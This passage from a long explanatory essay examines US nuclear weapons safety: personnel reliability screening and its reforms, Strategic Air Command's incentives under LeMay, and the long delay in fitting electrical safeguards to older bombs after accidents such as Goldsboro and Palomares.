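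Inspectors did audit hundreds of them. GAO reported that inspectors could mark down a commander for certifying someone improperly even if that person had gone on to work without any trouble. They also recorded faults that had nothing to do with reliability, such as the wrong colour of ink on a form. At one base, they recorded a major finding because the red stickers on certain files measured 1.5 inches instead of 2. A poor inspection result could cost a whole unit its authority to handle nuclear weapons.

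Commanders protected themselves by adding checks. One medical officer responsible for four sites ordered a complete review of every newcomer's records, even if they had already been in the programme for years. The review kept newcomers from working for six to eight weeks. The order went against Pentagon and Air Force rules, and he gave it only by word of mouth, but nobody in the chain of command objected.

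This is another example of the principal-agent problem described in the first section. Inspectors could see a missing signature but not whether a technician was trustworthy, so commanders concentrated on getting the signatures. A needless suspension did a commander little harm with the inspectors, while a missed entry could damage his career. The extra caution burdened the suspended staff and the colleagues who covered their shifts. The Defense Science Board estimated that the programme left units that looked fully staffed on paper 10 to 15 percent short. Longer hours made people more tired and stressed, which the programme was supposed to guard against.

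It is less clear how common all this was. The Independent Review relied mainly on conversations and gave no count of people who had skipped treatment or feigned stress. Welch led both that review and the Defense Science Board study, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. But Air Force officials later told GAO about the needless suspensions and the audits too, and nobody seems to have disputed that they happened.

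### The reforms and their effect

Welch and Harvey wanted commanders to suspend people only for an actual cause rather than a possible one. They recommended that inspectors stop auditing records and that people keep their certification when they move between bases. They also recommended removing guards from the programme, since commanders already had to judge whether a guard was fit to carry a gun.

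The Pentagon adopted much of this. The 2015 manual makes the commander "exclusively accountable" for judging fitness and forbids lower levels from adding requirements. Officials also reduced the standards to nine essential elements, which include a clearance, a medical evaluation, an interview with the commander and continuous monitoring by peers and supervisors. Inspections now come every 24 months instead of every 18. Inspectors ask staff how they would handle a hypothetical case, and Air Force inspectors open the files only if the answers are poor. The Navy kept a small audit, in which inspectors read a sample of health records from people recently certified or reinstated by commanders. The Navy's approach seems a sensible compromise, because good answers don't prove that a unit follows its own procedures.

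In 2016 the Air Force moved its guards to the Arming and Use of Force system, after trying the new standards at six bases. It also created a central office to review the files of people entering other nuclear jobs. Previously, the commander of the unit they were leaving reviewed their files. These commanders often had no nuclear experience and tended to be too strict or too lenient.

GAO found some signs of improvement, but almost all of them came from officials describing their own reforms. Air Force officials thought certification was faster and commanders had less paperwork. Officials at one missile or bomber wing that had just been inspected thought people were more comfortable admitting problems and mistakes. This effect matters most, but the evidence for it is the opinion of officials at one wing, who had an interest in the reform succeeding. The Air Force had not yet reviewed how well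 its new system for guards was working. Pentagon officials expected to need about 15 years to carry out most of the 2014 recommendations and measure the results.

One reform may have made being wrongly flagged have worse consequences for guards. Under the old system, a guard who lost certification could still guard something else. Guards are now checked under Arming and Use of Force, which applies to every armed guard in the Air Force, so a guard who fails must retrain for a different job or leave the service. The reform removed a duplicate set of checks, but it also gave guards a stronger reason to keep quiet about a problem.

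The Defense Science Board counted several earlier reforms over more than fifteen years, each followed by a short improvement and then a return to record-keeping. The Air Force substantially revised its manual, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program*, again in April 2024 to make commanders' decisions simpler and quicker. The manual forbids supplements and gives commanders an office to contact if a rule hinders them. These provisions address the right problem, since most of the needless checks had come from local additions. The Air Force was still simplifying the program nine years after the first reform, which suggests that the burden had not gone away.

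### What vetting misses

A perfectly run programme would still miss some insiders, meaning people who use authorised access to do harm. In their guide to insider threats, Bunn and Sagan warn managers not to assume that background checks will solve the problem. A check mostly covers someone's past, and people can change after they are hired. Checks can also fail, as when Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed lie-detector tests while he was selling secrets to the Soviet Union.

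Debt, heavy drinking and drug use are reasonable warning signs of carelessness, and they make a person easier to bribe or blackmail. These signs are much less useful for finding someone who acts from conviction, such as a field commander who would fire without orders to avoid defeat.

People often fail to act on warning signs. In 2009 Major Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas. Classmates and instructors had heard him defend violent extremism, but his official evaluations praised him. In *Insider Threats*, a book edited by Bunn and Sagan, Amy Zegart traced this largely to ordinary features of the Army. It was short of psychiatrists, and his superiors found it easier to move him on than to remove him. In the same book, Jessica Stern and Ronald Schouten examined the anthrax letters of 2001. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist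 at an Army laboratory, though he died before any trial. Ivins had told a colleague by email that he sometimes had paranoid and delusional thoughts, but he kept his access to anthrax.

These cases suggest that the duty to report on colleagues is the weakest part of any such programme, even though it is the most likely to catch a change in someone who has already passed screening. Reporting a friend is unpleasant, and the friend is probably harmless, as the screening example shows. People will report a friend more readily if they expect the friend to get help and come back to work.

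A programme that carelessly removes harmless people may also turn a few of them into real threats, and some will still know the site, its routines and its guards. Bunn and Sagan cite research on employees who sabotaged their employers' computer systems, most of whom acted after a grievance at work such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute. Losing certification over an old medical record is a grievance of this kind.

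## What did Strategic Air Command reward and punish?

Screening can keep unsuitable people away from nuclear weapons, but everyone else's daily behaviour depends more on what their commanders reward and punish. General Curtis LeMay set most of Strategic Air Command's rewards and punishments in his first three years in charge, from 1948 to 1951. He wanted crews who could carry out a nuclear attack at a few hours' notice.

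Much of the published history of his system comes from people who admired it. *SAC's Half Century* (2013) appeared in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the journal of an association that supports the Air Force. An Air Force institute commissioned Meilinger's *Bomber* (2012). Deaile, who wrote *The SAC Mentality* (2015), used to fly bombers, and Adams, who wrote *Inside the Cold War* (1999), rose from bomber pilot to become the command's chief of staff. These writers are good sources on what the command did, but their claims about how well it worked call for more caution.

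### Good scores against easy targets

When LeMay arrived in October 1948, his staff showed him practice bombing scores that he later called too good to believe. Crews had been dropping their practice bombs from 12,000 to 15,000 feet, far lower than they would fly in a war. At that height they didn't need oxygen, and their radar sets worked, though they often failed higher up. The targets carried reflectors that made them easy to find on radar, and Deaile adds that they were in the ocean with nothing around them. Crews practised where their equipment worked, and the command treated the results as a measure of readiness for war. This could have happened without anyone intending to deceive.

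LeMay thought his crews believed they were doing fine, and he wanted to show them they weren't. In January 1949 he sent every bomber that could fly on a mock attack against Dayton, Ohio, which the command had never used as a target. The crews had to bomb by radar, at night, from about 30,000 feet. LeMay recalled that not one aircraft completed the mission as briefed. Meilinger compared this with the command's own history and found it "not quite that damning". In one group of 15 bombers, for example, six turned back and three more could not drop because their radar failed, but the other six presumably did.

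The results were still very poor. The average miss at Dayton was two miles, while Deaile gives the average miss at the beginning of 1949 as 3,679 feet. If the two figures are comparable, crews missed an unfamiliar target by nearly three times their usual average.

Others had suspected a problem before LeMay. In April 1948 General Carl Spaatz, then head of the Air Force, worried that bombing was getting less accurate. Later that year the aviator Charles Lindbergh flew more than 100 hours with crews from six bases, at the Air Force's request, and reported that their standards were inadequate for an atomic force. Both men were outside the command, so they had less reason than its commanders to be reassured by its scores.

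### Checklists and points

When LeMay took over, the command was also crashing a lot of aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine puts the rate at 65 major accidents per 100,000 flying hours, and Deaile at more than 60. LeMay blamed many of these accidents on crews who skipped their checklists, especially pilots who thought they didn't need one. He made the aircraft commander and flight engineer work through 600 items before each flight. After an accident, the commander of the wing (the unit that ran a base's bombers and their support staff) had to fly to headquarters in Nebraska and explain it to LeMay.

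According to LeMay's director of operations, flyers and mechanics who ignored a checklist were in trouble even when no accident followed. This was probably the most useful part of the reform, because a crew that skips a step nearly always lands safely and so has little reason to be careful if commanders punish only accidents. Punishing the skipped step encourages care on every flight, provided that someone sees the lapse or admits to it.

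Within two years, the command had the lowest accident rate in the Air Force, according to its own history office. This claim is easier to believe than most because a crashed bomber is hard to hide. Neither Deaile nor the magazine gives the later rate, so it isn't clear how far it fell. LeMay was also keeping crews together for longer and improving maintenance, which would have reduced accidents too. Strict procedure probably saved many lives, but nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the checklists.

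LeMay also awarded points for almost everything a wing did and compared the totals. He could change the weights whenever he liked. If supply was in a bad state across the command, he made it worth more points, and "automatically people work on that". LeMay expected commanders to fix poor scores and replaced those who didn't. Every morning by eight o'clock he looked at how many aircraft and crews each base had ready. His staff also tracked re-enlistments, maintenance and venereal disease.

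Changing the weights let LeMay redirect thousands of people without telling any of them what to do. But an officer who spends more time on supply has less time for other work. Headquarters will see the effect in the next set of scores if that other work also earns points, but otherwise may not notice for a long time.

### Inspections without notice

The command had begun testing its units' readiness early in 1948, before LeMay arrived, and he turned these tests into the operational readiness inspection. Adams describes the inspections of later years. A tanker carrying 40 to 60 inspectors would appear without warning on final approach to a base, sometimes in the middle of the night. The inspectors first timed the crews on alert as they responded to a simulated war order. Then the wing had to bring all its other bombers to full readiness, with nuclear weapons loaded. After unloading the weapons,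 crews flew a simulated war mission with inspectors on board.

The inspection usually took a week or more, and the inspectors also looked at the hospital, the shops and the day-care centre. At the end, everyone gathered in the base theatre to hear the results. If the results were bad, the wing commander's superior would certainly be there, since he would have to explain them to headquarters. A wing commander who failed the inspection could lose his job.

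These inspections had real strengths. Surprise made it hard for units to stage a good performance, and the inspectors watched people do the job instead of reading files about it, as the later inspectors of the Personnel Reliability Program did. The grading was also strict. LeMay expected every wing to score at least 90 percent, and in 1949 only three did, while six rated fair and two were deficient.

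The inspectors, though, tested the "always" side of the always/never problem most thoroughly. A wing passed by getting its bombers ready quickly and flying the mission well. Its people also had to load and unload real nuclear weapons, and this extra handling created more chances for an accident. Inspectors could mark down a crew that loaded a bomb carelessly in front of them, but they couldn't see how it loaded bombs the rest of the year.

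### Competitions and spot promotions

LeMay's predecessor, General George Kenney, held the first bombing competition in June 1948, with ten bomber groups. LeMay made it an annual event, and winning crews went home as heroes. He also made everyday scores harder to inflate. Crews had to bomb from combat heights, and their targets, aiming points and directions of approach changed often so they couldn't memorise one run. Radar teams on the ground measured where each simulated bomb would have landed. They scored 888 runs in 1946 and 43,722 in 1950.

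A new school for selected crews marked them on method as well as results. Bombing made up 40 percent of the score, and the rest depended on whether the crew followed the checklist and how well the aircraft commander led, so a crew couldn't do well through luck alone.

Accuracy improved, but sources differ on how much. Deaile and Air & Space Forces Magazine both repeat a claim that bombing scores had improved by 500 percent by 1950. Deaile cites a *Time* article for this figure, and it is hard to see what it could mean, because a miss distance can't shrink by more than 100 percent. According to the command's own figures, which are more credible, the average miss fell during 1949 from 3,679 feet to 2,928 feet for medium bombers (about 20 percent) and 2,268 feet for heavy bombers (about 38 percent).

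The most unusual reward was the spot promotion, a temporary rise of one rank. The Air Force approved the first in December 1949, and LeMay promoted 237 officers in the first year. Wing commanders ranked their crews every quarter by bombing scores, tests and evaluations in flight, and the top 15 percent became eligible. Spot promotions peaked at more than 900 in 1959. The magazine dates the end of the scheme to 1965, but Adams, who held a spot promotion for over two years, gives 30 June 1966.

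Other parts of the Air Force hated spot promotions. Congress capped the number of officers at each rank, so every spot promotion left one fewer place at that rank for everyone else. The tanker crews who refuelled the bombers in flight belonged to the same command but couldn't get spot promotions.

Crew members gained the extra rank together, and all of them lost it if the crew failed a check flight. Adams writes that a "screwup" by any one member usually had the same effect, and that holding a spot promotion probably put more pressure on crews than people recognised. The magazine quotes Deaile on a harsher case: if a navigator broke his leg, his crew was no longer ready for its mission, and every member lost the promotion.

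Ranking crews against each other may also have discouraged them from helping one another. In a wing with 40 crews, only six could be in the top 15 percent. Graduates of the new school were supposed to teach the other crews what they had learned, but a sixth-place crew that taught the seventh too well could fall out of the top six. The promotions gave crews no reason to teach, though many must have taken pride in it, and none of this proves that crews held back.

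### Rewarding several tasks at once

Economists later worked out why rewarding one task can harm performance on another. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) extended the principal-agent problem to jobs with several tasks. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents expected them to drill pupils for the tests and neglect curiosity and clear writing, which the tests didn't measure. Another example is a factory worker paid per item, who therefore has a reason to run the machine until it breaks.

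A simple version of their model has a worker who divides his effort between two tasks. If t₁ and t₂ are the amounts of effort he puts into each, his average pay is

pay = β + α₁t₁ + α₂t₂

Here β is a fixed wage, and α₁ and α₂ are what he earns per hour on the first and second tasks. Suppose he cares how many hours he works in total but not which task he spends them on. If he moves an hour from the second task to the first, his pay changes by α₁ − α₂ and he is no more tired, so he will keep moving hours to whichever task pays more. If an hour of bombing practice earns five points and an hour of looking for faults earns one, he gains four points for each hour he moves. When nobody can measure the second task, α₂ is zero, and any reward for the first task draws effort away from the second.

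Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer may do best to pay a fixed wage, even if one of two tasks is easy to measure. This makes sense only if people will do a reasonable amount of both tasks without a reward for each, out of habit or pride or because their colleagues expect it. The employer can also give the two tasks to different people, or restrict what people may do rather than pay them to do the right thing.

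In the model, the more a score reflects luck, the weaker the reward attached to it should be, because most people dislike having their pay depend on chance. LeMay took the opposite view. He said he couldn't tell unlucky people from unskilled ones "because the results are the same". This has some merit, because a commander who accepts bad luck as an excuse will hear it often. But it means careful people get punished too, and they learn that being careful won't protect them if something goes wrong.

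LeMay dealt with the problem of several tasks by measuring more of them. He counted supplies, repairs and re-enlistments as well as bombs, and his checklists restricted what crews could do. This is reasonable for tasks that someone can observe, but it doesn't work for things that only the crew knows, such as a switch that someone set wrongly and then corrected. If admitting such a mistake led to a failed check, the reward for admitting it, α₂, was negative rather than just zero.

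### A crew with a fault to report

Suppose all six members of a crew hold spot promotions, each worth $1,000 a year (the figures are invented). On a training flight, the navigator sets a bomb-release switch wrongly because it looks just like the one beside it. He notices and corrects the mistake, and nothing happens. Other crews fly with the same two switches, so reporting the mistake might prevent an accident. But headquarters would treat the report as a failure, and all six men would lose their promotions.

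If they say nothing, there is a 10 percent chance that someone finds out. Each man would then lose his $1,000 and face a further penalty worth $2,000 for hiding the mistake. Keeping quiet therefore costs each of them an average of 10 percent of $3,000, or $300, while reporting costs $1,000 for certain. They have a financial reason to report only if the chance of discovery is above one in three.

| Invented rule | Cost per man of reporting | Average cost per man of keeping quiet |
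|---|---|---|
| Any fault costs the crew its rank, and hiding it costs $2,000 more | $1,000 | $300 |
| The same, but hiding it costs $6,000 more | $1,000 | $700 |
| A reported fault costs only an extra training flight, worth $50, while a hidden one costs the rank and $2,000 | $50 | $300 |

A small penalty for reporting a fault is enough to make reporting the better choice for a crew, even though the crew still loses its rank if it hides the fault. Tripling the penalty for concealment is not enough. If a commander worries that crews would become careless because they could always confess, he could treat a promptly reported mistake differently from a deliberate breach of procedure or the same mistake made five times.

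Sharing the penalty across the whole crew also matters. If only the navigator could lose his rank, the other five would have no money at stake in how he set his switches. When all six can lose their rank, each of the others could lose $1,000 through the navigator's mistake, so they are likely to check his work before the flight and help him if he is struggling. But once he has made a mistake, each of them could lose $1,000 if he reports it. Even if he is honest enough to give up his own $1,000, reporting would also cost his friends $5,000 in total.

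Group rewards thus encourage people to prevent each other's mistakes, but also to conceal the ones that happen. Some testimony supports the first effect. General William Martin, deputy commander of a bomb wing in 1950, thought spot promotions made crews more cohesive and professional. The concealment is inferred from the incentives, not from recorded cases. Successful concealment leaves few records, so it is hard to know how often it happened.

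The rule about broken legs makes the inference more plausible. A navigator with a painful knee had a strong reason to keep flying and say nothing, because five other men would suffer if he saw a doctor. He probably had more reason to avoid treatment than the staff in the Independent Review, who only feared leaving their teams short-handed.

### No forgiveness

An unofficial motto in the command was "To err is human; to forgive is not SAC policy." In 1974, long after leaving the command, LeMay told its new commander, General Russell Dougherty, never to condone a mistake that affected the mission, and added, "Don't you be remembered in history for a single mistake." Deaile's dissertation, also called *The SAC Mentality* (2007), describes perfection as the standard, particularly after 1957, when nuclear-armed bombers began to stand on constant alert.

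Strategic Air Command had an understandable reason not to forgive mistakes. One mistake with a nuclear weapon could kill a great many people, and someone who expects forgiveness may take less care. But the command had more than 280,000 people at its peak in 1962, and they must have made small mistakes every day. Refusing to forgive mistakes can make them rarer, but it can't eliminate them, and it makes it riskier to admit the ones that still happen. A commander most needs to hear about small mistakes, because he can still do something about them easily. The command later taught the same standard to its missile crews.

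Adams tells a story that shows how fear could keep information from LeMay even when he would have welcomed it. Warren Johnson, a young officer at headquarters, noticed that the command was using highly trained officers to run intelligence equipment on reconnaissance aircraft, when enlisted men could have done the work for much less money. His two superiors were afraid to take the idea to LeMay. Johnson badgered them until they let him present it himself, and they came along but wouldn't endorse it. LeMay called it the best idea he had heard in five years and told him to do it. The story is about staffing, not safety, and Johnson told it decades later. But if senior officers were that nervous about a proposal to save money, a sergeant was probably more afraid to admit a mistake.

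LeMay relied on more than fear. He pushed for better housing and food, and got airmen two-man rooms in place of open barracks. In his first year, the command's re-enlistment rate rose to 70 percent, compared with 40 percent in the Army, according to a *Newsweek* report that Deaile cites. Retention matters for safety because experienced people make fewer mistakes. Many people were evidently willing to stay under a strict regime, though the figures come from its early days, before crews had to live on alert.

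### Copying the system

In 1961 LeMay, by then head of the Air Force, sent one of his bomber generals, Walter Sweeney, to run Tactical Air Command, which flew the fighters. Sweeney brought the scoring system and rated every wing monthly, which the fighter pilots disliked. In August 1965 Sweeney's successor, General Gabriel Disosway, dismantled central control of maintenance and management and gave the wings more responsibility. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Changing of the Guard* (2006), this reduced delays in maintenance and supply during the build-up for the Vietnam War.

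The same article argues that central control at Strategic Air Command "stifled innovation, risk taking, and creativity". It does not separate the effect of the scores from that of LeMay's personality or of a mission that hardly changed for years, and fighter pilots had their own reasons to want the bomber generals out. Still, the contrast makes sense, because a bomber crew flew a route planned in advance and had to act in step, so headquarters could prescribe how to do nearly everything and score people on it. A fighter pilot over Vietnam had to respond to things no checklist covered. A points system is likely to capture less of a job the more that job depends on noticing the unexpected and telling others about it.

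## Why did safer weapon designs take so long?

Strategic Air Command's discipline could make a crash less likely, but once a bomber had broken up in the air, whether its bombs exploded depended on choices engineers had made years earlier. By 1973, American engineers knew how to make nuclear weapons much safer in fires and crashes. The government did not start modifying older weapons until 1984, and in early 1990 nearly half the stockpile still lacked the main electrical safeguard.

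### What protects a weapon in an accident

In a typical nuclear weapon, conventional explosive surrounds a core of plutonium or uranium called the pit. The explosive has to squeeze the pit evenly from all sides to produce a full nuclear explosion. A bullet or a crash will normally set off the explosive at one point first. A weapon is one-point safe if that lopsided explosion produces practically no nuclear yield.

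A one-point safe weapon can still scatter plutonium. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), a report by three physicists under Sidney Drell of Stanford University, estimated that one typical weapon could contaminate about 100 square kilometres if its explosive detonated, and about one square kilometre if the explosive only burned. Insensitive high explosive makes detonation much less likely. An impact at about 100 miles an hour can set off conventional explosive, but insensitive explosive requires 1,200 to 1,300. It also has only about two-thirds of the energy per pound of conventional explosive, so a warhead that uses it must be heavier or less powerful.

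The third safeguard protects the firing circuit. Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, developed it in 1972. They enclosed the critical parts of the circuit behind barriers that keep out stray electricity. Current can enter only through two switches, called strong links. One closes when it receives a specific coded signal from the crew, and the other when it senses motion that matches the weapon's planned flight. A short circuit in a burning aircraft is very unlikely to trigger either switch. The circuit also contains a weak link, a part such as a capacitor that the weapon cannot fire without and that fails at a lower temperature than the strong links. A fire should therefore disable the weapon before it can damage the switches.

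The Drell panel thought tests justified confidence that one strong link would fail in fewer than one in 1,000 accidents. If two links fail independently, both would fail in fewer than one in a million. As with two launch officers, this calculation holds only if no single cause can defeat both. A fierce fire might defeat both links, so the design also includes a weak link.

| Safeguard | Danger it reduces | Main drawback | US weapons that had it in early 1990 |
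|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and weak links | Stray current arming the weapon | Few; relatively simple and cheap | 52% |
| Insensitive explosive | Explosive detonating in a crash or fire | A third less energy per pound | 25% |
| Fire-resistant pit | Molten plutonium escaping in a fuel fire | Little use without insensitive explosive | Some of the newest |

### The standards of 1968

Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon committee that dealt with the Atomic Energy Commission, set numerical safety standards in two letters in the spring of 1968. The first letter limited the probability that faulty components would cause a nuclear detonation before the weapon received the signal that prepares it for use. The limit was one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal storage and operation, and one in a million per exposure or accident in abnormal conditions. Conditions count as normal if the weapon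 is required to stay in full working order, and as abnormal if it is not expected to.

The other letter covered one-point safety. If the explosive goes off at any one point, the probability of a nuclear yield equivalent to more than four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. The nuclear design has to achieve this without a separate safing device.

Walske's wording, "any one point", requires a design to meet the standard even if the explosive goes off at its worst point. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) describes how, without those words, someone could defend a design with a 1 in 1,000 chance of nuclear yield at that point by arguing that an accident had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting the explosion there, making the combined risk one in a million. The accident figure was much harder to justify than the yield figure, because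 nobody could know where a falling bomb would be hit.

For a stockpile of 20,000 weapons, the normal-conditions standard allows a total risk of about 1 in 50,000 (20,000 × 1 in a billion) over the weapons' lifetimes. Nobody can burn a million bombs to check the accident standard, and the Drell panel wrote that it was physically impossible to confirm such figures for every contingency. Engineers have to infer the figures from tests of parts and from possibly incomplete lists of what might go wrong.

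A threshold also gives designers no reason to do better than it requires. According to Stevens, who led the development of Sandia's electrical scheme, one of the laboratory's principles was that designs that met the standard should compete on cost, size and weight, with no reward for being safer. This stopped rival laboratories from selling designs on doubtful claims of extra safety. The Drell panel disagreed, arguing that there was nothing special about the one-in-a-million threshold and that designers should try to do better where practical.

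### Goldsboro and Palomares

In January 1961 a B-52 bomber on airborne alert lost its right wing near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs fell out as it broke up. One landed by parachute with little damage. The other fell freely and broke apart in a muddy field. Neither exploded, and five of the eight crew survived. The Air Force dug down 50 feet without recovering all of the second bomb, then bought the right to stop anyone from digging there.

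People have argued ever since about how close the first bomb came to exploding. *Brush with Catastrophe?* quotes the physicist Ralph Lapp, who claimed that the fall had set off five of six interlocking safety mechanisms. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, said he had seen a classified document that confirmed this. Schroeer, of the University of North Carolina, doubted that either bomb could have gone off.

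In 2013 Schlosser obtained a 1969 memo by Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia. According to Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data (2013), Jones was checking a popular account of the accident and found major errors in it, including an exaggerated yield. But Jones agreed that the danger had been real. According to Arms Control Wonk's summary of the memo (2013), three of the bomb's four safety devices had failed, leaving what Jones called a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch". The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina* quotes his conclusion that this type of bomb "did not possess adequate safety" for airborne alert.

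"Failed" may be slightly misleading. A bomb that leaves its aircraft and opens its parachute goes through much of what it would in an attack, so some of the devices probably worked as designed. The designers had not allowed for an aircraft breaking up and releasing its bombs. The second bomb also complicates the count. According to Wikipedia's *1961 Goldsboro B-52 crash*, the officer who disarmed the bombs found that bomb's switch in the armed position, though damaged, while the switch on the bomb with the parachute was still at safe.

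Counting safety devices isn't enough to tell how close the bomb came to detonating, because that also depends on how likely the last device was to hold. North Carolina was very lucky if stray current had a 1 in 10 chance of getting past that switch, but much less so if the chance was 1 in 10,000. Jones's judgement seems the best available, because he knew the hardware and was correcting an exaggeration, and it is enough to show that the bomb needed changing.

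Sandia had already designed a modification that would have made the bombs respond better in such a crash. The kits were ready, but the Air Force had not yet installed them. After the accident, officials took this type of bomb out of service until the work was done. Stevens knew of no procedure, then or later, for checking whether safety changes reached the weapons on time.

In January 1966 a B-52 collided with a tanker while refuelling over Palomares, Spain, and seven of the eleven crew died. The explosive in two of the bomber's four hydrogen bombs detonated on the ground and scattered plutonium. One-point safety is meant to prevent a nuclear explosion in such an accident, and none occurred. The United States shipped home about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation and did not recover the last bomb from the sea until April.

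Afterwards an Air Force committee under the physicist Edward Teller proposed a mechanical device inside bombs to further reduce the risk of a nuclear yield. One design would also have controlled who could use the weapon, and Jack Howard of Sandia urged caution about combining the two functions. A single device would probably do one of these jobs badly, because they require different timing. A safety switch should close as late as possible, once the weapon is irrevocably on its way to a target, while a lock against unauthorised use should open as soon as a valid order arrives, so that crews are ready.

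Sandia National Laboratories says the accidents of the 1950s and 1960s led it to strong and weak links. But Stevens admits that weapon designers did not fully appreciate the danger of accidents for several years after Goldsboro, partly because no group at Sandia had the job of acting as their conscience. Around the end of 1967, the engineer Tom Brumleve wrote an internal memo titled "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety", which pointed out how few people worked on safety compared with reliability. Managers withdrew the memo and kept a single copy on file. The laboratory created a nuclear safety department in 1968, the year a bomber crash at Thule in Greenland ended airborne alert.

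### Peurifoy and the older bombs

The new electrical scheme went into new weapons, but thousands of older ones remained in service. According to a tribute circulated by Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2019), Robert Peurifoy worked at Sandia for 39 years. He became director of weapon development in September 1973, and by the end of that year he had reviewed the stockpile and concluded that the bombs and missiles carried by aircraft were a serious safety risk. He proposed fitting strong and weak links to four types of bomb.

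Sandia's own senior managers were the first to reject the proposal to modify the bombs. When they heard it in February 1974, their reactions ranged from indifference to outright opposition. Two vice presidents successfully argued that the changes would suggest Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would replace the old ones anyway, and that the money would be better spent on research.

Peurifoy and his superior, Glenn Fowler, took the case to Major General Ernest Graves, who ran the weapons programme at the civilian agency. When Graves did nothing, they put their concerns on record in a letter in November 1974. They recommended retiring or modifying seven types of weapon and replacing four others by 1985. In the meantime, they wrote, someone should tell the secretary of defense about the risk, and the weapons should be kept on alert only for missions "absolutely required for national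 security reasons".

According to Stevens, the replies mostly delayed matters by asking for detailed studies of each weapon. Sandia invited officials to a briefing where they could see hardware damaged by fires and crushing tests, including a burned circuit board. General Graves and Don Cotter, the Pentagon's senior official for nuclear weapons, reportedly reacted angrily. Sandia kept giving the briefing, and by 1990 about 5,000 people had heard it. The letter had one early success. Cotter's assistant arranged for the only new bomb then in development to use insensitive explosive, which was much easier than changing weapons already on alert.

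Stevens was an ally of Peurifoy, and his history is more sympathetic to Sandia's safety engineers than to the officers they argued with. But others confirm the delay. In 1985 a presidential task group found it "distressing" that engineers had identified ways to improve safety in 1973 and nobody had begun modifying weapons until 1984.

### What the services stood to lose

Safer designs could make weapons less capable, which gave the armed services a reason to resist them. In 1983 the government chose conventional explosive for the W88, the warhead of the Navy's new Trident II missile. Insensitive explosive would have meant a somewhat smaller yield, about 10 percent less range, or seven warheads on each missile instead of eight. Officials also judged the safety benefit minor, because the Navy handled its missiles at isolated bases. Planners would have had to account for a lost warhead in every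 war plan in order to reduce the risk of an accident that would probably never happen.

The Drell panel described strong and weak links as relatively simple and inexpensive, and weight can't explain their delay. But modifying old bombs meant taking them off alert, and the money came from a programme that gave priority to building new ones. The expected replacements also made it easy to wait. If a modification takes three years and a new bomb is due in five, the modification adds only two years of extra safety. If the new bomb is still five years away five years later, the same reasoning leads to the same decision. An unsafe bomb can therefore stay in service for decades even though nobody decided to keep it that long.

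Even an installed safeguard could conflict with readiness. The B61-5, introduced in 1977, was the first bomb with the new electrical scheme. In Europe, F-4 fighters carried it, but they had no equipment for sending the coded signal to its strong link in flight. The Air Force chose to bypass that strong link when crews loaded the bomb, so the bombs stood on alert with one of their two main electrical safeguards already bypassed. Stevens thought the crew should have sent the signal later, when they entered the code that unlocked the bomb.

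The services could also point to their safety record. *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, a report to Congress by Kidder, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, called that record perfect because no accident in 45 years had produced a nuclear explosion. This was a reasonable argument against panic, but a weaker one against modifying particular bombs that engineers could show were unpredictable in a fire.

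### Who could insist

Defense Department policy in 1984 called for "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements", so the service that wrote the requirements had much of the say over how safe its weapons would be. A joint group of officers and civilians reviewed each weapon system, but an officer from the service using the weapon chaired the group, and most members reported to that service. A major who found a problem might have to tell his own superiors that their missile was unfit for use.

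Civilians could write a dissent. Groups produced about 50 minority opinions between 1960 and 1975, and the civilian agency's member, usually the only civilian with a vote, submitted more than 90 percent of them. Sandia's experts advised that member but could not vote. Dissents sometimes led to changes even after the vote was lost. In 1970 the civilian agency and two military organisations jointly dissented from a review of the Polaris missile, warning that a knowledgeable crew member could tamper with its launch circuits. The Navy then proposed some immediate fixes, and the two military organisations withdrew from the dissent. The civilian agency's member, Dick Shay, took the case to Walske alone, and the Navy eventually had to make changes costing millions of dollars.

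Walske intervened again in 1972, when the Army told him that its equipment for a new missile defence system met a standard of only one in 1,000. He asked whether the Army could support even that figure, and Stevens told him that it could not for accidents. Walske ordered a special assessment, and a Sandia analyst found that a single electrical fault could trigger the launch circuits of the Sprint missile. The Army fixed the problem before deployment. Walske worked for the Pentagon, which was the customer, and he had written the safety standard himself. Sandia's arguments seem to have worked much better when someone in his position wanted to hear them.

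Sandia was independent in some important ways. Its money came through the civilian agency and Congress and stayed fairly steady for decades. Its engineers spent whole careers on the same weapons, while officers moved on after a few years. But it had only one final customer. Stevens writes that laboratories had to compete for their assignments and could never regard them as permanent. Sandia treated delivery dates as absolute, and Peurifoy himself once helped document that other agencies had caused every late delivery.

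The managers who turned Peurifoy down in 1974 had further reasons to be cautious. Sandia had just had its first major layoff, and Congress was about to break up the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1975 officials studied whether to move the whole weapons programme into the Pentagon. Sandia's supporters objected that two agencies should each judge the safety of nuclear weapons. Sandia's independence had become an argument for its survival, but acting independently risked offending its customer. It isn't clear how much these pressures influenced the vice presidents, whose recorded objections were about reputation and money.

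### The missile on the alert bombers

The longest dispute was over the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried on alert. Its warhead had no strong or weak links. Critics had warned since 1974 that a fire during an engine-start drill, or another aircraft crashing into the parked bombers, might scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion.

In early 1988 Peurifoy, by then a vice president, invited the government's senior nuclear weapons council to Sandia to discuss the older weapons, but got no reply. The next year Sandia's departing president, Irwin Welber, signed a letter about the safety problems, and he got no reply either. He had softened the draft and sent it to a lower official than planned, to protect relations with the office Sandia reported to.

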